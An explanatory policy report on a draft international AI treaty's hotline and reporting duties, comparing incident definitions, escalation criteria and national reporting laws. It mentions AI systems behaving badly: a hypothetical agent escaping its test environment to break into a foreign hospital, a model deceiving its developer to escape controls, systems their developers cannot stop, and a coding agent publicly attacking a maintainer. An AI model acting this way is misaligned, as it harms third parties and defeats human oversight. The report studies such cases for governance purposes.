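# An International AI Hotline and Mandatory Reporting of Dangerous AI Development

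## What the proposed treaty would require

An international AI hotline is a permanent direct line between governments, reserved for urgent messages about threats from artificial intelligence. Under mandatory reporting, a law or treaty requires states and the companies that build AI to share what they know about dangerous AI development. Governments already have hotlines and notification duties for other dangers, such as nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. A draft treaty from 2023 includes both for AI.

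*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains the full text of a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". Andrea Miotti was then at the AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil was an independent researcher. They offered the draft as a template for world leaders and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. No state has signed or adopted it. The draft has fourteen articles, and Article VIII contains the hotline and the main reporting duties.

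### The compute cap

The hotline is a small part of the draft treaty, most of which supports a ban on large AI systems. Much of what states would have to report depends on that ban, so a few terms need defining first.

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, using huge amounts of text or other data, until its outputs improve. A training run is one such effort from start to finish. Researchers measure a run's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Each operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI chip in 2023, would take under twelve days to perform 10^21 operations and more than thirty years to perform 10^24, which is why developers connect thousands of chips.

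A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counts a model as frontier if it was in the top five by training compute when it was released. The compute needed to qualify therefore rises as developers build larger models.

Under Article II, each State Party (a state that has accepted the treaty as binding) would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. This ban would cover both military and civilian systems. Systems between that threshold and a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would remain legal, but anyone developing or using one would have to show that they follow safeguards such as third-party audits and information security. A separate clause would prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how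 much compute they took.

These limits are very low by industry standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, about 20 times the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before Miotti and Wasil published their draft. The table compares these figures with a later model and two limits that governments have written into law or regulation.

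| Limit or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the draft's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, regulation starts | 10^21 | 0.001 |
| Draft treaty, ban starts | 10^24 | 1 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | 10^25 | 10 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| US executive order of 2023, reporting starts | 10^26 | 100 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |

OpenAI has not published the GPT-4 figure, so Epoch AI estimated it from the hardware and the length of the training run, and marked the result as low-precision. For models with even less public information, Epoch AI uses a cruder method that infers compute from benchmark scores. When it checked that method against known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and 5 at most. Even if the GPT-4 estimate were five times too high, the model would still exceed the ban's limit by a factor of four. Epoch AI lists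 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which is at least ten times the limit, and its estimate for DeepSeek-v2, a much smaller Chinese model, falls right at the limit.

The draft has no exemption for existing models, so in any country that joined, possessing GPT-4 would be a breach from the first day. With the ban at 10^24, every frontier developer would already be publicly known to violate it, so a duty to report suspected noncompliance would reveal little new about them. If governments raised the cap above today's models, or adopted the reporting clauses without the ban, they would need another way to distinguish dangerous development from ordinary development.

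Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most use training compute, measured in operations, as a first filter. They do so because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count them. The proposed thresholds differ widely. Of the regulatory thresholds that the review compares, Miotti and Wasil's 10^21 operations is the lowest, and the others range from 10^23 to 10^25.

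Sources also disagree about which way the threshold should move. Miotti and Wasil expect states to lower it, because better algorithms will let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. Article III provides for a review in Geneva at least once a year. Epoch AI, which projected how many models will exceed various thresholds, concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Both points can be true, because a falling threshold keeps up with the danger but also overwhelms the people who read the reports.

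Article I of the draft also defines a FLOP too narrowly, as a 32-bit operation. Developers do most of the arithmetic in large training runs with 16-bit or shorter numbers, so the cap, read literally, would miss most of the computing it is meant to limit. The comparison above counts operations at any precision, which is presumably what the drafters intended.

### Article VIII, paragraph by paragraph

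Paragraph 1 would require each State Party to "establish and participate in" an international hotline for leaders to communicate directly about global security threats related to AI. It would connect every State Party, while the best-known precedent, the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963, connected only two capitals. Fifty parties would make 1,225 possible pairs. The draft does not specify whether leaders would share one network or have separate lines, or who would run the hotline.

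Paragraph 2 contains the states' duty to report. It covers four things:

- evidence of dangerous AI development
- "insights about dangerous capabilities"
- suspected noncompliance with the treaty
- any other issue that threatens global security

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to mass harm, whether or not anyone has used it that way. The draft does not define the term. Scholefield and colleagues quote a list from the research literature that includes cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). They also point out that tests for such abilities are immature, because rewording the prompts can shift a model's results considerably, and a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. An "insight" about a dangerous capability is therefore often a very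 uncertain research finding.

The sentence on states' reports doesn't specify who receives them. Since it directly follows the provision for the hotline, the natural reading is that states would send their reports over it. That would be awkward because the hotline connects heads of government, so a laboratory's test scores would go to presidents and prime ministers. The text equally supports reading the paragraph as a general duty to report, with the hotline kept for emergencies and officials handling the rest.

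Each State Party would also have to set up a "similar communication channel" for civilian AI developers, who would have to share the same categories of information as states. The last category is wider for developers because it includes issues that pose a *potential* threat to global security. Since a treaty binds states, each government would have to pass its own law before companies were obliged to share anything. The provision is misnumbered in the text, where a sentence numbered 3 runs on inside paragraph 2 and the following paragraph is also numbered 3.

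The word "civilian" means that military laboratories have no reporting duty of their own, even though Article II also bans military systems above the threshold. Other countries would learn what a military laboratory finds only if its government complied with paragraph 2, and a government secretly breaking the ban has the least reason to comply.

The final paragraph could in principle fill that gap by requiring states to establish "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers who report unlawful or dangerous development practices. Because the practice need only be dangerous, an employee could be protected for reporting something that breaks no rule. But the definition in Article I covers only reports to the state in which the practice takes place or to a trusted international agency, so it would exclude someone who warned a foreign government or a newspaper. If the state itself is responsible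 for the practice, only the international agency remains, and in Article VI the parties promise only to negotiate about one.

### Reporting clauses elsewhere in the draft

Article VIII is one of four provisions in the draft treaty that require states to report information to others. These provisions overlap but do not refer to one another.

Under Article II(5), states would monitor AI development, investigate credible threats, and report to the United Nations Security Council any individual or group they suspect of developing or using "highly dangerous" AI, or of attempting to. The Council could have difficulty acting on these reports, since any of its five permanent members can veto action, and they include the United States and China, where most frontier developers work. Article I defines "dangerous artificial intelligence systems", which include human-level AI and anything else that poses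 severe security risks, but it does not define "highly dangerous". A suspicion about a company could thus fall under both Article II(5) and Article VIII, and a government would have to decide for itself whether to call another leader, write to the Council, or do both.

Article IV would require states to develop and regularly test emergency plans for stopping a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model already in use. Under paragraph 3, they would also share information "in good faith" about the monitoring of AI capabilities and development. This looks like a duty to exchange information routinely, which would help states build a shared understanding before anything goes wrong. The draft does not connect this duty to the hotline, and no clause requires a government that receives an alarming report to put its emergency plan into effect.

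Article V would require each State Party to declare the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities". Each state would also recognise that this procedure must allow for full verification of declared sites and detection of secret ones, and would undertake to negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators to investigate inside its borders. This reporting clause goes further than the others in letting outsiders check a state's declarations. However, the draft does not give a number for a "large concentration". It defines advanced hardware as chips that developers can use to build systems above the Danger Threshold, and by the arithmetic above, a single good chip can reach 10^21 operations in a couple of weeks.

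The treaty could take effect quickly, because Article XIII brings it into force 60 days after the second ratification. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the draft's models, needed 43 ratifications. The low threshold would let two willing governments start a hotline without waiting for other countries. It would also let two states with no frontier developers bring the treaty into force, though their reports would contain very little useful information.

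### Related proposals

Other groups have proposed similar duties. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and other countries, held its third session in Venice in September 2024. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the participants. The session produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which calls for "emergency preparedness agreements" between states. Under these agreements, national AI safety authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires (warning signs, chosen in advance, that call for a response) and drawing up contingency plans.

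Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty starts with a hotline between leaders, while the Venice signatories want each state to first create an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents at home, and then have those authorities coordinate. The signatories' order seems sounder, because a leader can pass on only what someone in the government has already learned. The signatories also consider how to verify other states' claims, including their declarations of large training runs, an unsolved research problem, and they propose funds to work on it.

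Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Above a compute threshold, developers would have to submit to audits by government AI safety institutes, and states would pause a model's development if the institutes found its risk unacceptable. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use. The proposal has no hotline, but it does call on governments to legally require companies to report incidents of harm, even before any treaty exists. Scholefield and colleagues argue that people may act only once they have seen concrete harm, so a public record of incidents could build support for an agreement. These reports would serve as evidence for voters and legislators, whereas reports under Article VIII are meant to warn other governments and may contain details that no government would publish.

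*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a more recent and much longer text, also proposes a treaty to halt dangerous AI development.

Governments have chosen lighter commitments. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported in July that 29 countries had signed a treaty to set up that body, so states do sign AI treaties when the subject is cooperation. In November, a group that included Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, along with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed a non-binding declaration in Paris. It commits them to "early warning systems" for serious cyber and AI control incidents, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The United States and China agreed to set up their own incident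 channel in September 2026. Neither the declaration nor the channel brings the proposed treaty much closer to adoption. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump in November opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

In September 2026, Miotti continued the campaign in a somewhat different form. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* called for a worldwide ban on superintelligence that would leave other AI development alone, and suggested starting with agreements between pairs of countries.

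### What Article VIII leaves open

Miotti and Wasil did specify one message with some care. A state that wants to leave the treaty has to notify the UN Secretary-General and describe the extraordinary events that it believes have jeopardised its supreme interests, and its withdrawal takes effect six months later. So there is a recipient, a required content and a clock. The reports in Article VIII have much less:

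- There is no deadline. A government that reports an escaped model after a year has met the wording as fully as one that calls within the hour.
- There is no minimum severity. Nothing separates a catastrophe from a near miss or a worrying test result.
- Developers' reports have no stated recipient. A "similar" channel could lead to the company's own government, to foreign governments, to an international body or to other developers.
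- The content of a report is up to the sender. One sentence would do, without the name of the model, the evidence, or any word on whether the danger continues.
- No procedure lets the receiver check a report, or a silence. The verification language in Article V concerns chips and the sites that house them, and a count of chips gives no information about what a model can do.
- No penalty follows from failing to report. Article V has a general promise of "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, and Article XII leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means.

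Framework conventions, such as the UN convention on climate change, set out loose obligations first and leave the detail to later protocols. The draft could follow this model, with the yearly conference in Geneva working out the detail. But Article VIII neither names any protocols nor sets a timetable for negotiating them. Scholefield and colleagues, in their review, relay advice from two legal scholars, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, to name the protocols in the original text and attach a timetable so that such a convention doesn't stay vague.

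## What has to be reported, and at what point

A duty officer could not apply Article VIII as written, because its four categories only list subjects of concern. A usable trigger has to specify something the sender can observe and when the duty to report begins.

### Turning the four categories into triggers

Evidence of dangerous AI development comes closest to being measurable, because the draft regulates development by training compute. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would pass the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours at full speed. Real training runs are slower, but a report sent as a run crossed the threshold would still give other governments almost no time to object. The same chips would take nearly four months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a higher threshold would leave more time. With one as low as the draft's, the duty to report would have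 to begin earlier, for example when a developer approves the run or reserves the chips.

To require reporting of "insights about dangerous capabilities", states would need a list of capabilities, an agreed test for each, and a score that counts as dangerous. Otherwise, two laboratories with the same result could disagree about whether to report it. States would also need a rule for unclear results, which are common.

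Reporting suspected noncompliance raises the questions of how much evidence is needed and who should be told. The draft's hotline connects every State Party, so a government that reported its suspicion there might tip off the suspect. It also matters whether a state is admitting that one of its own companies broke the rules or accusing a rival. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, excludes attribution and intelligence sharing from the channel it proposes. That seems right for an urgent line, since an accusation tends to start an argument when both sides need facts. Inspectors or a conference of the parties could deal with accusations.

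The last category, any other threat to global security, is a catch-all. A treaty probably needs one because nobody can list every future danger, but the category should require a minimum severity and some link to another country. The International Health Regulations handle new diseases similarly. They have a short list of diseases that countries must always report and a decision test for everything else.

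### Events and findings

The four categories also mix events with findings. An event, such as a break-in by an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own), has a time, a place and often a victim. A finding, such as a test result showing that a model can write working cyberattacks, may have no victim. Its date depends on when somebody ran the test, and a better test next month may overturn it. But a finding can give governments weeks or months to prepare, whereas a report of an event often arrives after the damage.

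The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) helps to separate the two. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum also presented the scheme in May 2026 at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes three activities:

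- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, meant to help them prevent harm.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority that an event has met defined criteria. It usually goes one way, from company to government, and the law usually requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it while it unfolds.

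Article VIII puts a leaders' hotline, a duty to report breaches, and the sharing of insights about dangerous capabilities into one provision. The hotline is mostly a tool for response, the duty resembles incident reporting, and the insights fit best under information sharing. A single channel would therefore have to carry research findings, legal notices and emergency calls, which need different staff and move at different speeds.

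The Forum's members share capability findings voluntarily under an agreement they signed in March 2025. It covers "capabilities of concern", such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or operating autonomously. So far only members take part in the exchange, so a company's competitors may hear of a dangerous finding before any government does, unless the company briefs one separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) noted that details of how companies implement and use the agreement were unclear. The Forum has since claimed "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, without describing any.

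The Forum's members are the companies that a broad legal duty would burden, so its preference for voluntary sharing deserves somewhat less weight. There is a case for requiring developers to report at least some findings, because other developers and governments need time to respond. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that a developer can revise its own safety levels when it learns of new capabilities or risks elsewhere, and that reports could help with emergency planning.

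### Competing definitions of an incident

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, and the resulting danger to life or property needs an urgent, large-scale response. An event can qualify even if nobody has died. Their examples include thieves spreading the stolen weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a compromised AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries. The definition covers only discrete events, which excludes slow problems such as a model's gradual loss of accuracy. It also excludes test results, even alarming ones.

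The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm has occurred, from an AI hazard, in which harm plausibly could occur. *Anthropic Warns of AI Risks in US-China Competition* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI news, treats Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model for fear that people would exploit it as a precaution, and classifies the news as a hazard.

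The OECD has also drawn up a common reporting framework for AI incidents. According to NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870*, an international standards committee has turned it into a working draft that specifies the minimum information a report of an AI incident needs. This helps with the form of a message, but a government would still need a separate rule for when to send one.

Existing laws mostly require reports of harm. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53 requires companies to report stolen model weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or injury, though the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest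 Risks* describes the requirement more broadly. Under SB 53, a company must also report a model that deceives it to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

China's national cybersecurity standards body, TC260, sorts incidents at generative AI services into ten categories, including data leaks, cyberattacks and breaches of content security, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). It ranks their severity partly by the importance of the affected service and the size of business losses. This system makes sense for domestic regulators, but few foreign governments would want an urgent call because a chatbot had produced banned content.

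The United States entered its September 2026 talks with China proposing notices about AI incidents "that could threaten national security" (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The word "could" would include near misses, but each government would decide for itself what threatens its national security. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) makes shared definitions the first function of its proposed dialogue. That seems the right place to start, because existing definitions differ so widely.

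### An eight-step test for escalation

The most detailed attempt at a trigger comes from Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, who worked with the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact. In 2026 their team published a flowchart for deciding whether an incident needs attention beyond one country. It leads to one of three results: "escalate" for international coordination, "alert" as a warning to others, or "discard", which leaves any follow-up to national authorities. The user goes through eight criteria in order:

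1. Did AI help to cause the incident? If not, discard it. If the evidence is too thin to tell, keep the case open while investigating.
2. Is the system in scope? The team recommends excluding no field, not even the military.
3. Has a condition for immediate escalation occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or stop a system. Any one is enough.
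4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? If an earlier incident had the same root cause and falls within a window of about 30 to 90 days, assess them together.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale? If both are true, escalate.
6. Do other countries need to help contain the incident or respond to its spread? Confirmed harm in two or more countries also leads to escalation.
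7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others, even though the incident has stopped spreading? If so, escalate.
8. Was this a near miss that would have caused severe harm, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If so, send an alert. If not, discard it.

The third criterion is the most useful for a treaty because it lets a government act before anyone confirms harm. A developer may discover within hours that someone has copied its model, yet never learn what the thief did with it.

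The team tested the criteria on ten documented cases. Five led to escalation:

- state-sponsored hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage
- mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- an influence campaign by Russian military intelligence
- disinformation planted online for AI models to absorb in training

Two of the five cases led to an alert. In one, researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The other three cases were discarded: an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement, Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police about a user who later carried out a school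 shooting.

The people who designed the criteria did this walkthrough themselves, and there is no agreed set of right answers to compare it with, so it cannot show how often the flowchart would miss an emergency. It is better evidence of where the wording fails. For instance, the military case was discarded because of a military exclusion, although the second criterion is supposed to exclude nothing. The severity scale also worked poorly for psychological harm. The cases about deepfakes and chatbot users scored no higher than level 3 in any category and escalated because of the cross-border criterion.

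Gomez and Machado use the comparison with SB 53 and the EU AI Act to identify three rule designs that could cause developers to miss incidents. A rule may require confirmed harm, which the developer often cannot see. It may apply its threshold to each event separately, so that thousands of small harms never add up to a reportable incident. Or it may depend on a legal concept that is hard to test quickly. Under the EU Act, for example, a company might have to decide within days whether it has infringed duties "intended to protect fundamental rights", a question that courts can take years to settle.

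All of these patterns would carry over to a hotline. If domestic law does not lead a company to tell its government about stolen weights, the government may have nothing to pass on.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into the control systems of water plants without human help. Nobody has misused the model, and its weights are secure.

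The flowchart begins with a detected incident, which this arguably isn't. If an official entered it anyway, it would meet the first two criteria and fail the rest. The developer still controls the model, nobody has stolen it, and no harm has happened or spread. It isn't a near miss either, because a planned laboratory test is not a narrowly averted attack. The official would therefore reach "discard", even though every country with water plants would want to know.

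If the model in this case had instead given a tester expert-level help with a biological weapon, the third criterion could require immediate escalation, depending on whether help given to a tester counts. So an official might escalate a biological finding at once but discard an equally serious finding about cyberattacks, because the immediate triggers don't mention cyberattacks.

In the other case, an agent escapes a company's test environment and breaks into the computers of a hospital in another country. It reads patient records for four hours before the company stops it, though the hospital keeps running.

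The third criterion calls for escalation while the agent is loose and the company cannot confirm that it can stop it. If the company discovers the break-in a day later, when the agent is already off, that criterion no longer applies. The privacy harm probably falls below level 4. Only the hospital's country has suffered harm, and the harm is no longer spreading. The patients cannot regain their privacy, but the consequences may stay within that country. The incident would still lead to an alert if the hospital narrowly escaped something much worse and other developers' agents could fail in the same way. Otherwise, the flowchart discards it, even though one country's AI system broke into another country's hospital.

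The team recommends settling in advance how countries should coordinate when an incident appears in one country and its cause lies in another. A simpler reporting trigger would also cover such incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests notifying the other country when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in that country. A company could check for this in its own logs, without first estimating the harm. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts a hospital.

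The table applies these approaches to both cases and to a worse version of the hospital intrusion. Several entries are judgement calls, which is a problem for anyone who has to decide quickly.

| Approach | Dangerous test result, no harm | Hospital records read, agent already stopped | Same intrusion shuts the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Article VIII | Report | Arguable | Arguable |
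| Elmgren and Koh | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Gomez and Machado | Discard | Alert or discard | Escalate if severe |
| OECD terms | Hazard | Probably an incident | Incident |
| Triolo's trigger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chan's expectation | No | No | Yes |

The draft treaty clearly covers the test result but is vague about the closed hospital. Article VIII focuses on the development of dangerous systems, so an accident would have to qualify as evidence of a dangerous capability or as a threat to global security. Most of the other approaches clearly cover the closed hospital but not the test result.

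### When a duty would have begun for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, sorts those capabilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named it the company's first model at the Critical level. It began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

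A reporting duty could have begun at several points:

- The earliest is the day on which an internal test first gave OpenAI serious reason for concern. The word "insights" in the draft treaty is loose enough to include this, but outsiders would have trouble establishing the date.
- A rule based on unresolved danger would have started the clock by 7 August, when OpenAI said that it could not rule the level out.
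- A rule based on a confirmed capability would have started it on 1 September, 25 days later.
- A rule based on release would have waited until 3 September.
- Under a rule that requires harm, the finding alone would never have triggered a report.

Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government. OpenAI chose to publish its concern, so foreign governments could read about it on 7 August like anyone else. A notification would have been most valuable before that date, or if the company had not published its concern.

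Of these, the "cannot rule out" rule gives developers the best incentives. If the duty to report began only once a developer confirmed a dangerous capability, the developer could delay reporting by putting off the decisive test. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the duty applies while the developer cannot rule the capability out, so further testing may be the quickest way to end it. The drawback is that the rule is broad, because a company can rule out very little about a model it has hardly tested. A treaty could address this by setting required tests and a deadline for completing them, and requiring a report if the results do not exclude the dangerous level.

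The reporting trigger should depend on an outside test as far as possible, rather than on the company's own levels. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical and decided whether Astra met it, and another developer could set a different threshold. Companies might also become slower to announce that a model had reached a level if the announcement automatically triggered messages to foreign governments.

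### How low to set the threshold

A low reporting threshold produces more useful warnings but also more worthless ones. Suppose governments had to report one finding on each of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists at or above 10^25 FLOP, in each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy. That would produce 99 messages before anyone retested a model or released a new version. The draft's lower compute limits would make the number far larger. The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad definitions make it hard for officials to find the signals they could act on, while vague ones lead companies to report inconsistently.

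A high threshold fails in a different way, because it can exclude the reports that would give early warning. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A hotline that took reports only after losses on that scale would miss cases like the exposed Moltbook database, where researchers disclosed the flaw before criminals did serious damage. The same flaw on another platform might not be found in time.

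The Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing, and argues that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange could trigger a legal duty to report. That is plausible, but a purely voluntary system relies on companies to report, and they have the most to lose from disclosure. Mandatory and voluntary reporting can be combined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

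Governments could sensibly divide reports by urgency. The hotline would carry reports of a short list of events: stolen weights of a dangerous model, a system its developer cannot stop, and an AI intrusion into another country's essential services. Governments would not need to confirm harm before reporting these. Findings about capabilities and less serious near misses would go to technical staff through a routine channel, unless the danger was immediate. Only a few cases need to reach a president at once. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, also quoted by VOA, gives the example of an incident affecting the command and control of nuclear weapons.

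The first message should also require little analysis. The Forum notes that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the root cause by then. A sender could state the known facts first and correct them later. That makes a lower threshold easier to tolerate, because a false alarm does less harm when the sender can withdraw it quickly. Too many withdrawn alarms would still lead receivers to ignore the hotline.

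### What a message can carry safely

A report about a dangerous capability can spread the danger. If it includes the prompts or methods that brought out the capability, someone could use them to repeat the result with another model. Including a working cyberattack or a laboratory protocol is worse, because the reader may not need a model at all. Even if the report reveals only that something is possible, other groups learn that it is worth trying.

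Governments could also misuse reports. Many run offensive cyber units, which could exploit a reported software flaw before the maker fixes it. Under the draft, that report might go to every State Party. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement limits its members to using shared information for safety and security, but holding a rival intelligence service to such a promise by treaty would be much harder. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* also says that some safety tools are too sensitive to publish and sets out plans to share them through restricted channels.

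Most of what a government needs in the first hour is less sensitive. The European Commission has published a template for companies' reports of serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the OECD-based standard offers another starting point. Both deal with incidents, so a form for governments would need extra fields for findings. It could contain:

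- the sender, the time, and a person to call back
- whether the message concerns an event or a finding, and when it occurred or came to light
- the developer, with a reference number for an unreleased model
- the area of danger and its level on an agreed scale
- how certain the sender is, and whether anyone independent has repeated the result
- whether the model is internal, released or stolen, and whether its developer can stop it
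- what the receiver should do now, and when to expect an update

The form would leave out prompts, attack code, laboratory steps, model weights and the details of unpatched flaws. The sender could report those flaws directly to the company that makes the software, which needs the details to fix them.

In the water-plant case, a message could say that an unreleased model can attack a certain class of control system, that its developer has secured it, and that operators should disconnect such systems from the internet. Operators could do this without learning how the attack works. The message would still reveal that someone holds a model worth stealing, so it is safer to identify the developer by a reference number than by name.

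To find out what the agent touched, the hospital's technicians would also need the times of the intrusion, the network addresses it used and the accounts it entered. Those details could help an attacker too, but the hospital cannot clean its systems without them. The sender could give the general warning over the governments' line and share the technical details only with the hospital and the response team helping it.

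## The duty on developers and the protection of insiders

A government can send a warning like this only after someone tells it what happened. This is usually the developer, which runs the tests, keeps the logs and stores the model weights. The hospital might notice an intruder on its network, but it could not easily tell that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose it was. If the developer stays silent, its government has no evidence to report and so does not breach Article VIII of the draft treaty.

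A domestic law can require a developer to report, but the report also has to reach an office that deals with foreign governments. In the United States, this means the federal government, since the Constitution bars states from making treaties. But the two US laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents are state laws, and developers send those reports to state offices.

### Existing reporting laws

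California's law is SB 53, whose text is in *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

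The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains, Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as some used in healthcare, and its reports go to national authorities. Article 55 matters most for frontier developers. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its reports go to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets out deadlines and other details.

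China's main rules cover cybersecurity incidents in general. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them in September 2025. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* is an unofficial English translation.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code | China: incident rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 1 November 2025 |
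| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of systemic-risk models | Companies that run networks, or provide services through them, in China |
| What | Critical safety incidents; large developers also summarise risks from internal use | The same | Serious incidents; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm to networks, systems or data above a severity threshold |
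| How soon | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services; in emergencies, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the same in emergencies | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Cyberspace authorities; also the police if critical infrastructure is affected |
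| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by other Chinese laws |
| Passing to another government | Allowed to the federal government; no mention of foreign ones | Allowed to "other governmental entities" | Allowed to foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements | Not mentioned |

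*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* also claims that no jurisdiction outside the EU required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. SB 53 was in force by then, so this is wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, counted four jurisdictions with such mandates in November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. It included China because a 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to report illegal content to the government.

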